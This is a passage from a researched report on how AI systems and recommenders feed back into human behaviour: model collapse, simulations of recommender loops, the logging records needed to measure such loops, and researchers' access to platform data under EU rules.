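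Some of this dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that researchers have used eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to a catastrophic one. A model that loses a few regional words but otherwise works well has collapsed under some definitions but not others. For someone worried about cultural variety, the loss of rare material may matter more than average error, because a model can still score well on average after losing a small community's way of speaking.

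The studies also differ in how much real data they keep, whether they replace or accumulate the rest, and how large the training sets are. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists these among the conditions that determine whether training stays stable. The experiment in which each model trains only on the previous model's output is best read as a worst case. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of crawlable pages still had no AI text in August 2026, and developers also have older copies of the web.

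### Is there still an untouched group?

Keeping old text doesn't help if people have changed. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that AI may influence people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. For example, a company could pay people to write new essays without a chatbot, but those people may have been reading chatbots' prose for years. Filtering out AI-generated text wouldn't remove that influence.

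AI may have generated some of the data that is assumed to come from people. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that AI output has appeared in the labels that companies and researchers pay online workers to produce.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent reference point for AI. Their results suggest that independence is a matter of degree, since "delve" barely rose in the general sample of podcasts. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that nobody yet knows how often people let AI make important decisions for them. But as AI's influence grows, researchers will find it harder to say what people would have done without it, and they can answer only narrower questions with the available substitutes for a group that AI hasn't influenced.

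Archives from before 2022 are free of chatbots' influence and very useful for checking detectors, as in Visokay and colleagues' study. But to estimate what people would be writing now without chatbots, researchers have to extend old trends. Liu's estimate of the rise on Stack Exchange ranged from 10% to 21%, depending on how the trend was fitted and how the sites were weighted. The problem gets worse with time, since forecasts that assume growth of 1% and 2% a year differ by 1 percentage point after one year but by about 11 after ten.

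Early and late adopters experience the same news and prices in a given year, so comparing them helps separate AI's effects from those causes. But from their first days on Copilot, the late adopters in Hicke and Tomlinson's study used it differently than early adopters did, which suggests that the two groups already differed. Late adopters also read AI-written pages and talk to colleagues who use chatbots, so the comparison could miss much of AI's effect on society.

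An outage cuts off all of a chatbot's users at once, whatever their reasons for using it, which could help separate adoption from imitation. Suppose words that chatbots overuse are normally 14% above trend on a website, but only 4% above it on a day when every major chatbot is down. Direct use of AI would then account for about 10 points, and the remaining 4 could come from imitation or from text that people had prepared earlier. However, an outage can't undo what people have already learned, and in practice they can usually switch to another chatbot. For example, when GPT-4 was missing from WildChat for four months in 2023, GPT-3.5 was still available.

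Staggered access is better, especially if a company chooses the order at random. It might release a new version in half the regions in January and in the rest in July. If by June the variety of people's writing had fallen by 5 points in the early regions and by 2 points in the others, the new version would account for about 3 points. The other 2 could come from unrelated trends or from AI text that crossed between regions. The comparison ends in July, when everyone has the new version, and it can't measure the effect of chatbots that people in both groups had already used for years.

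When no unexposed group remains, researchers can sometimes compare different things that the same people do, as Yakura and colleagues did with words. The same approach could work for opinions if chatbots strongly favor one answer on some questions and barely favor any on others. Researchers would ask a population both kinds of question every year and check whether answers moved toward the chatbots' answers only on the questions where chatbots have a strong leaning. This comparison would not detect changes that chatbots cause across all the questions, such as a change in how willing people are to form an opinion without asking a chatbot.

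## Simulations of the complete loop

In a simulation, software stands in for both the recommender and its users, so researchers can turn off retraining to see what changes, which outsiders can't do on a live platform. They can run the same simulated users through the same months twice, once with retraining and once without, and compare the results. They can also simulate years of use without putting real people at risk. However, the results apply to a real platform only as far as the simulation resembles it.

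*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes two uses of simulation. Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods looked nothing like a real city, but it showed that one simple preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregation. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a physical model of San Francisco Bay and calibrated its pumps with measurements from the Bay. The model indicated that a proposed dam would not improve the city's water supply and would do great ecological damage. Most simulations of recommenders are closer to Schelling's model, because they show what a loop can do under certain assumptions.

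### A hundred users, a hundred rounds

Much of this work builds on the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. Each of its 100 users has fixed tastes, and each item has fixed attributes. Together, these determine how much a user would benefit from an item, which is called its utility. Users can judge most of an item's utility in advance, but the recommender has to infer it from their choices.

In each round, the recommender ranks the items for each user, and ten new items appear among its suggestions. The user then picks one item. Her choice depends on how good the item looks to her and how high it is on the page:

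appeal = expected utility × rank^(−0.8)

Suppose a user expects a utility of 0.5 from a video about financial collapse and 0.8 from a cooking video, and the recommender ranks the collapse video first and the cooking video second. The collapse video's appeal is 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, and the cooking video's is 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46. The user therefore watches the collapse video, although she would have preferred the cooking video.

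The recommender then retrains on a log that contains only her choice. It treats the choice as evidence of her taste (algorithmic confounding) and tends to rank similar videos higher for her and for users like her. The next round begins with the new ranking, and she can't pick an item she has already picked.

Chaney and colleagues ran this process in two ways. In one, users saw new items in random order for 50 rounds, then the recommender trained once and stayed the same for another 50. In the other, the random phase lasted ten rounds and the recommender retrained in each of the remaining 90. They paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, measured how far the two users' choices overlapped, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that had access to everyone's true tastes.

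When the recommender was trained only once, paired users became slightly more alike than they would have been with the ideal recommender, then returned to that level. With repeated retraining, this excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility had generally become more like their partners.

This is good evidence that retraining can make people's choices more alike, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate feedback. The recommender that trained once could suggest only items from the first 50 rounds, and users may have already chosen its best suggestions. The model also keeps users' tastes fixed, so it leaves out any effect of recommendations on what people think.

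### One line of code

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) reproduced the study with *T-RECS*, their open-source tool for simulating recommenders. They ran each algorithm 400 times and again found that repeated retraining made users much more alike than a single training did. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due to a programming error.

The work was difficult because the published description left details unclear, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after the round in which it appeared. The team held meetings about the meaning of single phrases. Of 15 earlier simulation studies they reviewed, 12 had used purpose-built software. Shared tools should make such details easier to check. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) lists several others, including RecSim NG, RecLab and SMORES.

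Winecoff and colleagues report that, during the replication, they at first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's estimate of those tastes. This changed one line of code among hundreds but led to a different conclusion, that two common types of algorithm made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, but they measure different things. People with similar tastes should often choose the same items, and an ideal recommender helps them do that. If a recommender only treats two people as similar, it will still give them similar suggestions, so their choices will overlap even if their tastes don't. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and every algorithm except random recommendation still made the pairs' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did. Their finding about the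 whole population is therefore more reliable than their finding about similar users.

Papers usually differ by more than one line. Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulation papers on filter bubbles, two attributing them to the algorithm and two to users' own behaviour. One measured how far each user's choices moved between rounds, another the overlap between pairs of users, and another the gap between men's and women's preferences. The papers also made different assumptions about users and items, so nobody could tell why their conclusions differed.

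### Groceries and restaurants

Newer simulations start from real records and vary the adoption rate, which is the probability that a simulated person picks something from the recommender's list instead of choosing independently. They usually measure variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when choices are evenly spread and approaches 1 when nearly all of them go to one item. For example, a customer who buys coffee and tea five times each has a coefficient of 0, which rises to 0.4 if she buys coffee nine times and tea once.

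Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. The simulated customers shopped on the same days as the real ones and bought the same number of items, but the simulation chose the items. The recommender retrained every month for two years. Going from no adoption to full adoption made the average customer's purchases more evenly spread, lowering their Gini coefficient by 11% to 35% depending on the algorithm. But with most algorithms, purchases across all customers became more concentrated. LightGCN, the algorithm with the strongest effect, recommended only the 20 most popular items at full adoption and more than doubled the similarity between customers, whereas NeuMF reduced that similarity by a third.

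Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, found the same pattern in New York. They used records of 1,083 people from Foursquare, an app for logging visits to places. They took the type of place each person visited, such as a restaurant, from the records and simulated which specific place the person chose. A simulated person who ignored the recommender either returned to a familiar place or explored a new one nearby.

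With an algorithm called MultiVAE, full adoption lowered the average person's Gini coefficient from about 0.2 to 0.09 but raised New York's as a whole by 47%, to 0.70. People were trying new places, but often the same new places as one another. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of the links between people and venues in the real data, and for 57% of the new links in the simulation. Results for Tokyo were similar. A simpler algorithm, ItemKNN, slightly reduced concentration across New York.

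Both studies compare people who follow a retrained recommender with people who ignore it. This comparison measures the recommender's total effect, but not how much of that effect comes from feedback. Mauro and colleagues got much the same results when they retrained daily instead of weekly, but they didn't test a version without retraining. A later simulation by Weng, Mauro and colleagues included one, so it is better evidence of how much feedback contributes.

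### Gains that seem to vanish

A further study by the Amazon team, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, February 2026), seems to contradict both of these. It simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, with eight algorithms and 24 monthly rounds of retraining. Individuals' choices at the end of the simulation were generally more evenly spread when adoption was higher, especially in music. But at any fixed adoption rate, individual variety fell over time, and the team concluded that the apparent gains were "illusory".

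Some invented Gini coefficients show how both findings can be true:

| | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows recommendations | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Everybody follows recommendations | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Mauro and colleagues' comparison corresponds to comparing the values down the last column, where recommendations make people's choices more varied. The February study also compares the values along each row, where choices become less varied over time.

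Only comparing adoption rates within the same month shows the effect of recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. People who never followed a recommendation also narrowed their choices, so the recommender can't be responsible for the whole decline. "Illusory" is therefore too strong, since in the music data people who followed recommendations still ended up with more varied choices than those who didn't.

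The simulation's rule for choices made without the recommender may explain much of the decline. Under this rule, simulated people choose from a set in which 40% of the items are currently popular, 40% are their own past favourites and 20% are new to them. The set is updated every month, so popularity and habit can reinforce themselves even without a recommender.

The measure may also contribute, because it covers only items a person has already consumed. Someone who has bought coffee ten times and nothing else has a coefficient of 0, the score for perfect variety. If she then buys tea once, the coefficient rises to 0.41. As people's histories grow, the gap widens between how often they have consumed their favourites and how often they have consumed things they only tried, so the coefficient can rise even while they keep trying new things.

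### How simulated people behave

Every simulation needs a rule for how people respond to recommendations. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) uses a very simple one, in which each user picks an item at random from a list of 30 recommendations and nearly always rates it highly. Over 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and products, nearly every algorithm concentrated its recommendations on fewer items. Re-ranking the lists to favour less popular items had lasting benefits, but these were sometimes small where users had rated few of the available items.

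These simulated users can't reject the whole list or find anything elsewhere, which probably makes the loop too strong. Studies also differ on which algorithms concentrate choices the most. MultiVAE ranked highest in Mauro and colleagues' New York simulation, but it was among the lowest on the two datasets that Holzleitner and colleagues report in detail. The studies used different data, choice rules and algorithm tuning, so a company couldn't tell from them whether MultiVAE would be good or bad for variety on its own site.

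Many of the most striking results also assume an adoption rate of 1. Sharma and colleagues' estimates imply that recommendations caused only about 8% of visits to the Amazon pages they studied, so a rate of around 0.1 would be more realistic there. The rate may be higher on other sites. Lucherini and colleagues cite YouTube's 2018 statement that 70% of views came from recommendations, though some viewers would have found the same videos anyway.

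Some researchers now replace fixed rules with agents built on language models. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, gave 1,000 agents personalities, memories, daily schedules and budgets. In one test, each agent saw 20 films and had to pick out those that a particular real person had rated. The agents found 79% of the rated films when the list contained ten, but only 38% when it contained two.

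Agents can also be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on tasks that involved an AI assistant. The simulated users were more cooperative and uniform than the people, showed too little frustration, and gave more positive feedback. If the same is true of simulated viewers, a simulated Marta might never tire of collapse videos, and the loop would look stronger than it is.

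Designers of simulated users often give each agent one trait for what it likes and another for how long it browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that the browsing trait also changed what the agents liked, which distorted their satisfaction scores. An experimenter who made simulated users more active could then mistake the resulting change in their tastes for an effect of the recommender.

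### From a model to a platform

A simulation becomes evidence about a particular platform when researchers estimate its main parameters from that platform's data. They could estimate the adoption rate by comparing users' choices with those of a holdout group. Most of these models assume that recommendations don't change users' tastes, and surveys in the same experiment could test that assumption.

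Matching past data is a weaker test, because researchers can adjust a model until it fits. Lucherini and colleagues reproduced an earlier model of how posts spread on Twitter, in which about one post in a thousand became popular, similar to the rate on the real site. But the original researchers had tried many settings and picked the ones that best matched Twitter, so the match shows only that the model could be right.

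It is harder to adjust a simulation to match records that don't exist yet, so researchers might publish its predictions in advance. For example, they might forecast that the share of visits going to the most popular tenth of a city's restaurants will rise from 33% to between 36% and 39% within six months, and then check this against the new records. They should also publish a simple forecast that just extends the existing trend. If the simple forecast is equally accurate, simulating the loop has not improved the prediction.

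*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) mentions an easier check, in which researchers run a simulator on several systems whose relative performance they already know and see whether it ranks them correctly. Bougie and colleagues did something similar by comparing simulated results with those of real A/B tests. They also report that settings chosen with the simulator increased engagement among real users. This is encouraging for predicting engagement, but it doesn't test forecasts about variety or opinions over several years.

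A model with the wrong causes can still make a correct forecast. In the linear model of Marta's homepage, a large shock without feedback and a small shock with a strong loop can produce the same records. If the site didn't adapt, her estimate would rise just as much in the first case but much less in the second. The most informative forecasts are therefore about changes a company is about to make, such as pausing retraining in randomly chosen regions.

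## The records that measurement needs and who can see them

Checking a forecast about a pause in retraining would require records that companies rarely share. Pedreschi and colleagues call for data from each cycle of the feedback loop on what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions.

These records would show the feedback loop operating, but not always why an outcome changed. If Marta's video site redesigned its homepage in the same week it retrained its model, either change could explain a jump in her viewing. Researchers therefore also need a dated log of product changes and experiments, and outcomes measured outside the platform, such as Marta's survey answers.

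### What one row should contain

For a recommender, each row of data could describe one video on one of Marta's pages:

| Column | Marta's entry | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| User code and time | User 4071, 3 March, 20:15 | Changes in people and changes in who uses the site |
| Video and position, even if she ignored it | Collapse video, third of 20 | Growing taste and growing exposure |
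| Probability that the site would show it to her | 0.9 | The effect of the video and the site's reasons for choosing her |
| Reaction | Watched for 11 minutes | Seeing a video on the page and watching it |
| Model version and its training data | Version 41, logs up to 2 March | Retraining and adaptation to her recent watches |
| Product changes and experiment group | New layout since 1 March, control group | Feedback and engineers' decisions |
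| New uploads on the topic | 900 that day | Changes in ranking and changes in supply |
| News in her area | Bank failed on 2 March | Feedback and outside events |
| Survey answer | 30 out of 100 | Changes in opinion and changes in clicks |

Knowing the probability that the site would show a video to a given viewer lets researchers give more weight to the kinds of viewers who rarely see it, as Krauth and colleagues do. This works only if the site sometimes shows the video to viewers of each kind. If it never shows collapse videos to people who watch only cooking videos, weighting can't show how they would react, so the site has to make a small share of its choices at random.

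The table can't include causes that nobody thought to record. Random assignment can deal with those causes, so the experiment group is the most valuable column in the table, provided that at least one experiment changes whether the feed adapts.

For a chatbot, each row could describe one answer:

| Column | Marta's entry | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| User code and date of first use | User 882, joined in May | Changing habits and new arrivals |
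| Place in the conversation | Opening question | Her own interests and replies to the chatbot's wording |
| Summary of question and answer | Asked about a crash, got eight bad facts out of ten | What she asked for and what the chatbot added |
| Model version and memory setting | Version 7, memory on | A new model and adaptation to her |
| Sources of that version's training data | Shares from user chats, ratings and AI-written text | Feedback and other changes in the model's style |
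| Experiment group | Old version until July | The new version and events in the same months |
| Survey answers | Crash 88 out of 100, saw friends twice this week | Changes in what she types and changes in her life |

The training sources are the hardest of these entries to get, and Qiu and colleagues lacked them in their WildChat study. To fill this gap, a developer could report the share of training text that came from each source and the dates the text covers, without publishing the text itself.

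### Measuring at every retraining

Pedreschi and colleagues propose measuring outcomes each time a company retrains its recommender. A shop could measure the variety of its customers' purchases before the first retraining and after every one, to see how many rounds it takes for the variety to change. A chatbot's developer could measure the variety of the model's language in the same way.

A plain before-and-after series would mix up retraining with everything else that happened in between. Suppose a shop's variety score is 60 in November, and 56 in December after a retraining. Christmas shopping might explain the drop. To find out, the shop could randomly divide some of its customers between three models in December:

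| Model | Variety score in December |
|---|---|
| November's model, not retrained | 58 |
| Retrained on purchases that followed random recommendations | 59 |
| Retrained on ordinary purchases | 56 |

The score fell by 2 points even without retraining, so Christmas or some other outside change caused that drop. Fresh data raised the score by 1 point. The influence of earlier recommendations on the data lowered it by 3 points, which is the effect of feedback through one round of retraining. The two retrained models would have to learn from equal numbers of purchases, because otherwise the 3-point drop might reflect a difference in the amount of data.

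The shop would need to save its models, define variety the same way every time, show some customers random recommendations and run three models at once. Doing all this at every retraining would be demanding, especially when retraining is frequent. A service that updated its model every 45 minutes, about the delay at Yandex Music, would go through 32 versions a day, and users would not answer a survey for each one.

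Logs are better than surveys for measuring changes at this pace. With a million users in each group, a company could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.004 standard deviations in something it logs, but with 10,000 survey answers in each group, the limit would be about 0.04. If each weekly retraining moved opinions by 0.001 standard deviations in the same direction, comparing one week's model with the next would not reveal the shift, but it would add up to about 0.05 standard deviations in a year. A company could detect that by keeping one group on January's model until December, although that model would go out of date.

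The company could also run a cheaper test without involving users. It could archive one version of the recommender each month, then give every version the same 1,000 saved viewing histories and the same list of videos to choose from. If the December version produced less varied pages than the January version, neither new uploads nor new users could be the direct cause. The test would measure change in the recommender, not in people, and the company would need its log of product changes to separate the effects of retraining from those of redesign.

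Measuring at every retraining is much more practical for chatbots, because developers release new versions only a few times a year. A developer could ask each version the same questions several times. It could also release a version to regions in random order and survey users before and after.

### Asking a regulator for private data

European law gives outsiders a right to request some of these records. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes to these companies' data that Article 40 offers researchers. Article 40(12) lets researchers ask a company directly for data already public on its site, such as posts. Article 40(4) lets researchers at research organisations apply for private data, which might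 include the videos Marta saw and ignored. Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health, children or mental well-being.

Applications for private data go to national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides. This was Ireland's regulator for 15 of the 25 services covered at the time, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

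A delegated act, which sets detailed rules under the main law, came into force on 29 October 2025. It gives the regulator 80 working days, which can be extended, to send the company a request or tell the researchers why it won't. Companies should publish catalogues of the data they hold and give approved researchers supporting documents such as changelogs. A good changelog would supply much of the missing record of product changes.

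The first applicants have had little success. One team, which describes its experience in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. It found, among other things, that the team hadn't said enough about its independence from commercial interests or sufficiently proved that it could keep the data secure. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the rejection.

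The non-profit AlgorithmWatch also applied in the first week. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search, and how many just read the AI-written overview. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for private data, according to the European Commission. By mid-September, more than ten months after applications opened, they had approved none, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, 2026).

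Access is difficult partly because researchers must say exactly which data they need before they have seen what exists. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that this could keep out researchers who have already failed to get broader access. The catalogues should help, but according to Bruns's notes they are underdeveloped and highly superficial so far. Researchers have also asked for records of the companies' own A/B tests, which would be especially useful for attribution because the companies have already done the random assignment.

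A right of access also doesn't help if a company never kept the record. Under the delegated act, a company can ask the regulator to amend a request for data that don't exist. A site that overwrites its old models and doesn't log the videos people ignore could truthfully say it has no record of either. Rules about which records companies must keep may therefore matter as much for measuring feedback as rules about who can see them.

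### Fines, findings and public posts

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Its main cases on researchers' access have concerned public data. In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and in October it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for the same failure.

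The Commission has also begun to act on feedback loops. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender breaks the Act because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. This is not a final decision. The largest platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators, so the Commission may be able to examine evidence that researchers are still waiting for.

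Until August 2024, many researchers and journalists used Meta's CrowdTangle tool to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then closed it and now offers the Meta Content Library, which researchers have to apply to use. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), TikTok also has an application process, X charges for data except in cases the DSA specifies, and Bluesky provides an open interface.

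These tools may not return everything users can see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that companies decide which formats, kinds of account and older records to include, and that researchers have complained of unexplained rejections and long delays. Missing records can look like social change. If a site held 1,000 posts about a crash in March and 1,000 in September, but its research tool left out a third of the March posts, researchers would see a 50% rise that never happened. Even a complete archive of public posts wouldn't show which ones the recommender chose for Marta.

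Researchers have weaker rights to data in the United States and Britain. American senators proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 to give approved researchers access to platform data, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. American researchers have mostly relied on companies' voluntary tools, volunteers and documents released in court cases. They can also apply under Article 40 without living in the EU, but only to study risks there. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require companies to give information to online safety researchers, but the Act doesn't give researchers any data until ministers make those regulations.

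### How far the rules reach chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The designation covers search more clearly than conversation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but that this is only part of its user base and many chats involve no search. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question is unsettled. If regulators decided it did not, researchers could study how ChatGPT chooses and cites news sites, but might not get records of how people's conversations about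 loneliness change over a year. The route for public data is little help because these conversations are private.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means systematically collecting, documenting and analysing relevant data throughout the system's lifetime (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*). High-risk uses include many in hiring, education and credit. A general chatbot or a video recommender doesn't become high-risk just by having many users.

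The Act also regulates feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. This rule would apply to a hiring system that learned from the careers of people it had helped to select, but not to Marta's homepage.

Even for high-risk systems, monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The rule doesn't require a comparison group or a survey of the public, or give outside researchers access to the results. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, but a slow change in how millions of people write or argue probably wouldn't count as such an incident.

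Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could help companies monitor both high-risk and ordinary systems. They found requests for feedback in 32 generative AI products and features. Feedback can reveal faults quickly, but it comes only from people who choose to give it, and they may not notice a gradual harm, as the French loneliness trial suggested.

### Feeds that researchers can build

Some routes need no permission from a company. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe three obstacles for outsiders on closed platforms: they can't change the system, they can't observe what it does to each user, and they don't know how it produces its results. Browser extensions, donated data and open platforms each overcome some of these:

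| Route | What people saw | How they reacted | How the model was retrained | Control over the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Yes, in that browser | Yes, in that browser | No | Only after the platform sends the page |
| Data donation | Sometimes | Usually | No | None |
| A researcher's own feed on Bluesky | Yes, in that feed | Likes, replies and reposts | Yes | Yes |

Bluesky separates its network from the services that run on it, so outsiders can build feeds, apps and moderation tools for real users. Condom-Tibau and colleagues use the term "open-platform field experiments" for studies that use this openness, and they set out a complete design for one on Bluesky. Researchers on such a platform can supply all three records that Pedreschi and colleagues ask for, because they run the recommender themselves.

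The researchers could use this to measure feedback directly by comparing two feeds with the same algorithm and starting model. One feed would retrain every week on its own users' likes, and the other on an equal number of likes from a separate group of volunteers who see randomly chosen posts. Neither feed would use a person's recent likes in any other way. The researchers would randomly assign people to the two feeds and survey them at the start and after six months. Any difference beyond chance would come from feedback through retraining. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per feed, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for answers to the first survey.

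Results from Bluesky might not apply to Facebook or TikTok. Bluesky's users chose an unusual platform, and the volunteers could switch to another feed whenever they got bored. A model trained on a few thousand people would also learn less than one trained on hundreds of millions, so its feedback loop might be weaker. Creators would have little reason to adapt to such a small feed. The experiment could still show whether the loop can change opinions at all under realistic conditions, which neither a simulation nor a scripted account can do.

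Pedreschi and colleagues suggest that large platforms allow something similar, through interfaces that let outsiders form experimental groups and change a recommender's settings. This would combine the control of an open platform with the users of a closed one. It would also let researchers alter what users see, so someone independent would have to review each experiment first.

### Privacy, secrets and dependence

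The strongest reason to restrict these records is privacy. Replacing Marta's name with a number doesn't make her anonymous if the table shows that user 4071 watched her town's council meeting, her niece's school concert and a video about a rare disease. Chat records can be even more revealing. A person who donates data from her feed may also be sharing her friends' posts.

The delegated act allows for this by letting regulators require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without taking a copy away. Researchers can also ask for less data. To learn whether viewers of collapse videos became more worried, they need each viewer's topic counts and survey answers, but not the titles of everything else the viewer watched. A company could release only averages, but these can hide opposite changes in different groups. Frik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 people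 from 75 countries in which average ratings of chatbots concealed the preferences of minority groups.

*Beyond Disinformation* notes that privacy law can also slow researchers down, even after the DSA makes data easier to get, because they must justify why processing personal data is in the public interest. That requirement is reasonable for private chats but harder to defend for public posts. Weller noted that platforms had told the Commission that researchers couldn't be trusted with data the platforms regularly sell to customers.

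Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because attribution rarely depends on them. To separate feedback from an engineer's decision, researchers need to know, for example, that the weight given to replies changed on 1 March and who got the new version, but they may not need the weight itself. They do need to know about every important change, as the dispute over Facebook's 63 emergency measures showed. Under the delegated act, a company's commercial interests can justify stricter conditions, such as keeping the data on a secure server, but not automatic refusal.

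Security is a more serious concern. Spammers could use a detailed account of how a system ranks posts to promote their own, and anyone who stole a table of private chats could use it for blackmail. Applicants for private data must meet strict standards for storage and access control, which reduces the danger but favours wealthy universities. A shared secure facility, run by a public body, would let smaller teams meet the same standards.

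The cost to companies depends on how much they must keep. A site that shows 40 videos a day to each of 100 million people would produce 4 billion rows a day, or 400 gigabytes at 100 bytes per row. Keeping the rows for a random 1% of users would take about 1.5 terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running extra models and surveys would cost far more than storage, so it makes sense to require them only of the largest services. Researchers have extra work too, such as applying separately to every platform they want to compare.

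Money and access can also make researchers dependent on the companies they study. Frik and colleagues worked with eBay, which employed two of the four named authors, and this let them question 24 of the company's experts. That arrangement is sensible for designing a better feedback form, but it would be a poor way to find out whether eBay harms its customers. Article 40 reduces this dependence because a regulator, not the company, chooses who gets the data. Researchers must publish their results free of charge, and the company can't restrict the software they use to analyse the data.

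The company still prepares the data and might leave something out, by accident or on purpose. Volunteers could help researchers check for gaps. Suppose 500 people install an extension that logs the videos shown on their homepages, 200,000 in all, and agree to let researchers match these with the company's table. If the table contains only 180,000 of them and the missing tenth looks random, most results will be about right. If most of the missing videos are about financial collapse, the researchers will know not to use the table to study Marta.
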